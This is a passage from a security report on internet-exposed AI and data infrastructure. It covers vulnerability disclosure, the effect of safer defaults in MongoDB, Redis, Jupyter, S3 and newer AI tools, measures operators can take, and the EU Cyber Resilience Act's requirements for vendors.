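People who favour publishing argue that operators can't protect themselves from a problem they haven't heard of. Ollama's memory flaw is evidence for this, since the fix was available for weeks without any sign that it was urgent. Cleo's customers also upgraded much faster once the danger was public and official.

Publication can also put pressure on a vendor. The customary 90-day wait before publication gives the vendor both time to work and a deadline. When SemiAnalysis published a finding about one GPU provider's network, the provider's marketing team asked twice for it to be removed or reworded because it might damage the brand. Nanos and colleagues kept the finding and corrected a date. But pressure does not always work. ThreatRoad's *Bleeding Llama* describes a group of Ollama flaws that was still unpatched after 90 days, and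 years of public requests have not persuaded Ollama's developers to add a login.

The argument against publishing advisories is that attackers read them too, and often act on them before operators do, as they did with LMDeploy and MLflow. Scans for Heartbleed started within 22 hours of its announcement. An attacker who reads an advisory on the first day may have weeks to exploit the flaw before an operator who patches monthly fixes it.

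One compromise is to tell large operators first. NVIDIA runs a programme that gives cloud providers details of flaws before it publishes them, so they can have the fix ready for customers. Nanos and colleagues recommend that every GPU provider join. The programme doesn't directly help a researcher who runs the same software on her own rented machine, because she learns of the flaw on the same day as attackers.

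AI may be weakening the case for keeping flaws secret. Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, argues that a flaw found with AI is hardly secret, because others can find it with the same model. His reasoning is sound, but Nanos and colleagues found no resulting jump in published flaws in most of the software they checked. They did find an increase at companies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with AI, but those companies also had an incentive to publicise their results.

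Withholding an advisory after an open-source tool has been fixed protects operators very little, because attackers can study the corrected code. A clearly marked security release, with a CVE on the same day, lets operators learn about the flaw as early as attackers can. Developers can omit sample attack code, which may slow down less capable attackers, but the notice must include the affected versions and the urgency to be useful.

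Anyone can already try to connect to a dashboard that has no login, so with misconfigurations the sensitive information is which servers are open and who owns them. LeakIX lets people search its scan results, which operators can use to check their own addresses and thieves can use to look for targets. It offers to remove entries when the owner asks, but this helps only owners who know they are listed. Someone who finds open servers can avoid the problem by publishing how many there are and sending the addresses only to the operators and hosting companies that can close them.

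## What changed defaults and operators' own checks have achieved

A safer default reduces the number of newly exposed servers without anyone having to warn operators individually, but it doesn't change existing servers. The evidence for this comes from counts of open servers before and after vendors of older software changed their default settings. Other changes in the same years could also have affected those counts, and nobody has run a trial comparing the old default with the new one.

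### Four changes of default

MongoDB and Redis are databases, and Amazon S3 is the storage service that calls its folders buckets.

| Software | Change | Open before | Open after | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | Listens only on loopback: official Linux packages from version 2.6, all copies from 3.6 (2017) | Nearly 40,000 (February 2015) | At least 35,000 (December 2015); 3,100 (January 2026) | Attackers wiped tens of thousands of servers in early 2017 |
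| Redis | Refuses outside connections unless the operator sets a password or bind address, from version 3.2 (2016) | No good count | 9,916 (about 2017); over 8,000 (2020); 39,405 (2022) | Different companies made the counts |
| Jupyter | Login on from version 4.3 (December 2016) | No count | 313 of 9,549, or 3.3% (June 2021) | Nothing to compare with |
| Amazon S3 | Blocks public access to all new buckets (April 2023) | 1.5% of buckets (2023) | 1.48% (a year later) | Amazon's web console already did this |

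MongoDB had the largest fall, but its first attempt at a safer default achieved little. A user reported in February 2012 that the database listened on all interfaces, and the developers took more than two years to change this, according to Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid!* Shodan found nearly 30,000 open servers in July 2015 and expected the new default to solve the problem. *It's Still the Data, Stupid!* reports at least 35,000 that December, and the most common version was 3.0.7, which was supposed to have the safe setting.

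Shodan suspected that operators were overriding the default, or upgrading while keeping their old configuration files. MongoDB's documentation suggests another reason. From version 2.6 to 3.4, only the official packages for the main Linux families listened on loopback, so people who installed the program another way still got a server that listened on every network interface.

Version 3.6 closed this gap. MongoDB's *Bind to localhost by default* describes the change, which the developers announced in May 2017, along with a startup message explaining to operators why remote connections fail. *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back* (Morag, 2026) reports a January 2026 Shodan search that found more than 200,000 MongoDB servers, 3,100 of them open. That is about 90% fewer open servers than Shodan found in 2015.

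The new default probably explains part of the fall, but attacks on exposed servers may have contributed. In early 2017, according to SecurityWeek, attackers hijacked more than 33,000 MongoDB servers, deleted the data and left ransom notes. Many owners must have closed or abandoned their servers afterwards, although SecurityWeek reported that some restored their data without fixing the setting and were hit again. Without yearly counts between 2017 and 2026, it is impossible to tell whether the fall began with the attacks or with version 3.6.

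The creator of Redis, who writes as antirez, didn't think a loopback default would work. He expected users who couldn't connect to make the database listen on all interfaces, exposing it again. He designed "protected mode" instead. If the operator has set neither a password nor a bind address, Redis accepts outside connections but replies only with an error message that explains the danger and lists the ways to allow remote access. The hospital researcher who couldn't load her dashboard would have seen such a warning on her screen.

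The early results were excellent. *An Overview of Redis Security*, a set of slides by antirez, reports that 3 of the 2,429 servers running Redis 3.2 were open a few months after its release. Later counts are less encouraging. In *The Number of Unsecured Redis Servers Keeps Declining*, written for the company behind Redis, Haber (2020) gives totals that rose from 9,916 to 17,443 in a year and then fell to more than 8,000. The last figure, from Trend Micro, covers servers with neither a password nor encryption. Censys (2022) found 39,405 open servers, or 11% of all the Redis services it could see.

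About 73% of the open servers running the ten most common versions in Censys's list had a version with protected mode, so old software doesn't explain most of them. Censys found that the official Docker image for Redis started with protected mode off, and antirez heard of ready-made cloud machines whose installation script removed it. Haber assumed that administrators had deliberately turned it off, but people who used this image or these machines never saw the warning. antirez concluded that safe defaults which users can easily disable reduce incidents "by some percentage" but don't make them rare.

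For Jupyter, the best evidence comes from comparing versions. On June 3, 2021, Karl, Musch and colleagues (*No Keys to the Kingdom Required*, 2022) scanned nearly the whole IPv4 internet for 18 programs that let any visitor take control if no login is required. They report that fewer than 5% of the Jupyter Notebook servers ran very old versions, but that these made up 80% of the servers open without a login. These figures imply that about 250 of fewer than 480 old servers were open, compared with about 60 of the other 9,000.

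According to the same study, most of the open notebooks ran releases from slightly after the change, when the login was already on by default. Both statements can be true only if "very old" includes those releases. Exposure caused by the old default will eventually end as old installations disappear, but operators can keep switching off the login in new ones.

Karl and colleagues also compare Jupyter with Hadoop, a system for processing data on many machines, which never required a login by default. Of 923 Hadoop servers, 60% were open. Zeppelin, which is a notebook program like Jupyter but has no default login, is a closer comparison. Only 7.9% of 1,033 Zeppelin servers were open. The default login probably helped Jupyter a good deal, but the comparison with Hadoop may overstate its effect.

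Amazon's decision to block public access to all new buckets by default (AWS, 2023) had no visible effect on the share of buckets that are public. The block keeps a bucket private even if somebody later adds a rule that would make it public. But buckets created through the web console had come with the block since 2018, according to AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022), so the change affected only new buckets created with scripts and other tools. It did not affect existing buckets.

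Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* reports that the share of buckets with the block rose from 73% to 79% in a year, while the public share stayed at about 1.5%. The extra protection must have gone mostly to buckets that were already private. If the number of buckets had grown by 10% and none of the new ones were public, the public share would have dropped to about 1.36%, so some customers presumably kept making public buckets. Many have good reason to, since companies publish websites and downloads from them. The block still protects private buckets from later mistakes, a benefit that the public share doesn't measure.

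### How open servers outlast a new default

Karl and colleagues rechecked the 4,221 open systems in their scan every three hours for four weeks. At the end, more than half were still open. About 43% could no longer be reached because somebody had shut them down or put them behind a firewall. Only 139, or about 3%, stayed online and began requiring a login, and some of those were half-installed websites that an attacker may have finished setting up.

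Upgrades barely contributed, since only 101 of the systems changed version during the four weeks and an upgrade often keeps the operator's old settings. If a vendor adds a login today, most of the existing open servers will therefore probably stay open until their owners retire them.

New servers can also start with old settings. Shodan suggested in 2015 that cloud companies were slow to update their machine images, the ready-made copies customers use to start new machines. The security company Rapid7 (2017) found that most providers of such images did not offer secure ones for the databases it examined. Morag searched three months of uploads to Docker Hub, a public library of container images, and found 763 images that made MongoDB listen on all interfaces without requiring a login. Most had a few hundred downloads, but two projects had more than 15,000 each. Such an image is harmless until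 somebody publishes its port, which is normal for a database that other programs need.

A login also protects only the program it belongs to. Pluto Security examined an add-on with over 400,000 downloads that lets an AI assistant work in a Jupyter notebook. Two of its functions required no login, and one of them let a stranger silently connect the assistant to a different notebook server. A researcher who had set a strong token on Jupyter could still be vulnerable through the add-on.

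A login gives little protection if strangers know the password, as with LiteLLM's example key, or can copy it and use it indefinitely, as with a Ray token sent unencrypted.

### Whether strict defaults backfire

The main objection to strict defaults is that they annoy people, who then do something less safe. After Jupyter turned on its login, many users were locked out of notebooks they had used for years. Karl and colleagues found a question about this on Stack Overflow, a programming help site, with more than 80,000 views. The accepted answer included a warning that removing the password was "very unsafe", followed by instructions for doing it.

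Redis's protected mode had a similar reception. In *Redis template no longer works for separate data container*, a user of the forum software Discourse reports that the new mode stopped one container from connecting to another. The user's "caveman solution" was to add a few lines that turn protected mode off at every rebuild. The user suspected that a better fix would allow connections only from the container network, but left that to somebody else.

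The scans suggest that only a minority of operators use these workarounds. Leaving aside half-installed websites, every program in Karl and colleagues' scan with more than about 5% of its servers open had no login by default. Among programs that were safe by default, the share of open servers was 3.9% for JupyterLab, 2% for the network tool Consul and 0.1% for Kubernetes. Kubernetes still had 495 open systems because so many people use it. An operator who disables the login ends up roughly as exposed as everyone would have been without a default login, so workarounds reduce the benefit of a strict default much more often than they make things worse overall.

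The objection is stronger against loopback defaults than against logins. An operator who wants to share a program that listens only on loopback has to undo the default, and may leave the program unprotected. A login can stay on while colleagues use the program. This fits the low rates for Jupyter and Open WebUI and the high rate for Ollama, which has only the loopback default. MongoDB is a partial exception, since its numbers fell a long way after it adopted the loopback default everywhere.

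### AI tools with stricter defaults

Cloudflare has gone further than these older vendors by removing the workaround. Its AI Gateway does much the same job as LiteLLM, but Cloudflare runs it for the customer. *Cloudflare AI Gateway Makes Authentication One-Way* (2026) dates the change to November 3, 2026, and Cloudflare's *Authenticated Gateway* confirms the rules. Every new gateway requires a login, and trying to create one without it returns an error. Customers may leave an older open gateway as it is, but once they turn the login on, they can't turn it off. Gateways that Cloudflare creates automatically on a customer's first request also have the login turned on.

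Cloudflare can enforce this because it runs the software, so its customers can't keep an old version, copy an insecure configuration file or use someone else's container image. The makers of Ollama, MLflow and LiteLLM don't have that control, because operators run their own copies and can change them. They could still require a login by default, as Ray increasingly does. LiteLLM has tightened its defaults, but MLflow's login is optional and Ollama still has none.

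Cloudflare's change doesn't close its older open gateways or stop thieves from using a leaked token. The announcement also doesn't include the number of gateways that were open beforehand, so outsiders have no baseline for measuring the effect.

Newer AI tools are repeating the history of Redis and MongoDB. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 91.8% of internet-facing servers for MCP, the standard that connects models to outside tools, had no login. MCP's designers originally expected the model and tool to run on the same machine, where the operating system controls access. They added the network version later, and the usual setup program creates a server without a login.

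*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) gives a much lower figure, 6.8%, but it comes from checking the servers' code for risky settings, and many of those servers may never be reachable from the internet. The study traces most of the exposure to three settings that recur in templates: listening on all interfaces, accepting requests from any website, and turning the login off. Both studies recommend keeping the login on unless the operator explicitly disables it.

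### What operators can do themselves

Operators can take the measures below without waiting for vendors. The measures follow from how the attacks work, but nobody has published before-and-after counts for them comparable to those for changed defaults.

An operator can scan its own systems from outside. The online shopping company Shopify has built an internal tool, Overexposed, to do this. According to InfoQ's *Shopify Overexposed Scans GKE Ingresses and Cloud Run for Exposure* (2026), the tool finds programs on Cloud Run, Google's service for running containers, and the points where outside traffic enters Shopify's Kubernetes clusters on Google's cloud. It then checks which of them anyone on the internet can use without a login. Because a company knows the names of its own services, it can also test websites that an ordinary internet scan would miss.

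Such a tool covers only the places it has been set up to check. It would miss the hospital researcher's GPU if she had rented it from another provider with her own credit card. The test also has to recognise each product. Karl and colleagues ran two leading commercial scanners against 18 decoys that had no login. One scanner flagged five of them and the other flagged three. One of the scans took several hours, and attackers broke into some of the decoys before it finished.

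Companies can also put all internal tools on a private network, behind a proxy that checks each person's company login. Cloudflare's *Identity-aware controls are now available in AI Gateway* (2026) describes this arrangement for AI Gateway. The freight company Flexport uses it, and one of its security engineers told SiliconANGLE (2026) that shared keys make it "almost impossible to tell who is using an AI service." With personal logins, the company can see who sent each request and block one person without changing everyone's key.

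The proxy fails if there is a way around it. A researcher might start a new dashboard and forget to put it behind the login, or leave its port open so strangers can connect directly to the machine. Cloudflare has a setting that guards against the first mistake by blocking traffic to every hostname in the customer's account that has no login rule. The setting doesn't guard against the second, because that traffic never passes through Cloudflare.

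A company can also give researchers a platform that isolates their work automatically. When somebody creates a Ray cluster on Red Hat's platform, the platform adds network rules that keep other programs from connecting to the cluster. It also gives the cluster's machines certificates to identify each other and encrypt their traffic, and puts the dashboard behind the platform's own login. Researchers don't have to know about these protections, but the protections cover only clusters created on the platform, and a researcher who finds the platform slow or has run out of GPU time may go elsewhere.

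Other measures limit the damage after a break-in. The hospital can replace permanent keys with credentials that expire after an hour and open only one folder. A thief who copies a credential then has at most an hour to use it, although an intruder who stays on the machine can often request a new one. Companies seem to find this hard to do. Datadog's 2026 *State of Cloud Security* reports that the share of AWS users with access keys more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026.

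A spending limit caps the loss from a stolen key to a paid model. Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026) describes limits that block further requests once a user or a gateway has spent a set amount. A separate feature flags sessions that are unusually expensive compared with the user's own past month, but a thief who spends modestly would trigger neither control.

The hospital can also keep finished weights in storage that the notebook's credentials can't open, and let only the model server read them. A stranger who gets into the notebook would still find the training scripts and some patients' letters, but couldn't read the finished weights from there. This fails if the notebook also holds a login for an MLflow tracker that fetches weights for its users, and it doesn't protect weights that are still on the training machine.

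Finally, the hospital can limit its machines' outgoing connections to a short list of addresses. This would have hampered both campaigns against Ray, because a cryptocurrency miner has to connect to its owner's pool and the intruders' programs came from outside. The rules should be in the cloud provider's settings, as they were for Karl and colleagues' decoys, because an intruder with full control of a machine can delete any rules stored on it. But the intruders in the second Ray campaign fetched their instructions from GitLab and GitHub, which many research teams need to allow. Limiting outgoing connections also doesn't stop theft through replies to incoming requests, which visitors tried on InferD's LiteLLM decoy.

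### What EU law requires of vendors

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, requires software and devices supplied commercially in the EU to have a secure default configuration and suitable protection against unauthorised access, such as a login (Annex I). A vendor and a business customer can agree on a different configuration only for a product made to order. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these requirements apply from December 11, 2027.

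Each vendor decides what its product needs through a risk assessment, which must consider reasonably foreseeable use as well as intended use. That would make it harder to defend a missing login by arguing, as Anyscale did, that the software is meant only for controlled networks. After two campaigns against open Ray clusters, a vendor would struggle to argue that it could not foresee people running the software outside such networks. But the requirement is not yet in force, so no regulator or court has applied it to a case like this.

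The duty to report began earlier, on September 11, 2026. A vendor that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the responsible national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours, and send more detail within 72 hours. It must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and doesn't require a CVE. On a plain reading, that could include a missing login that the vendor considers part of the design.

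The Act treats open-source projects differently depending on who is behind them. It doesn't cover developers who publish free software without any commercial activity. A company that gives a program away but uses it to make money may count as a manufacturer, with the full set of duties. "Open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that support a project over the long term, have fewer duties than manufacturers. They must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities in software they help develop, but they can't be fined. Ray now belongs to the PyTorch Foundation, while Anyscale sells products based on Ray, so the foundation and the company may have different duties for closely related software.

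The Act regulates vendors, so it doesn't oblige the hospital to close its firewall. Products on the market before December 11, 2027, have to meet the rule on defaults only if the vendor substantially modifies them after that date. The duty to report exploited vulnerabilities applies to them either way.
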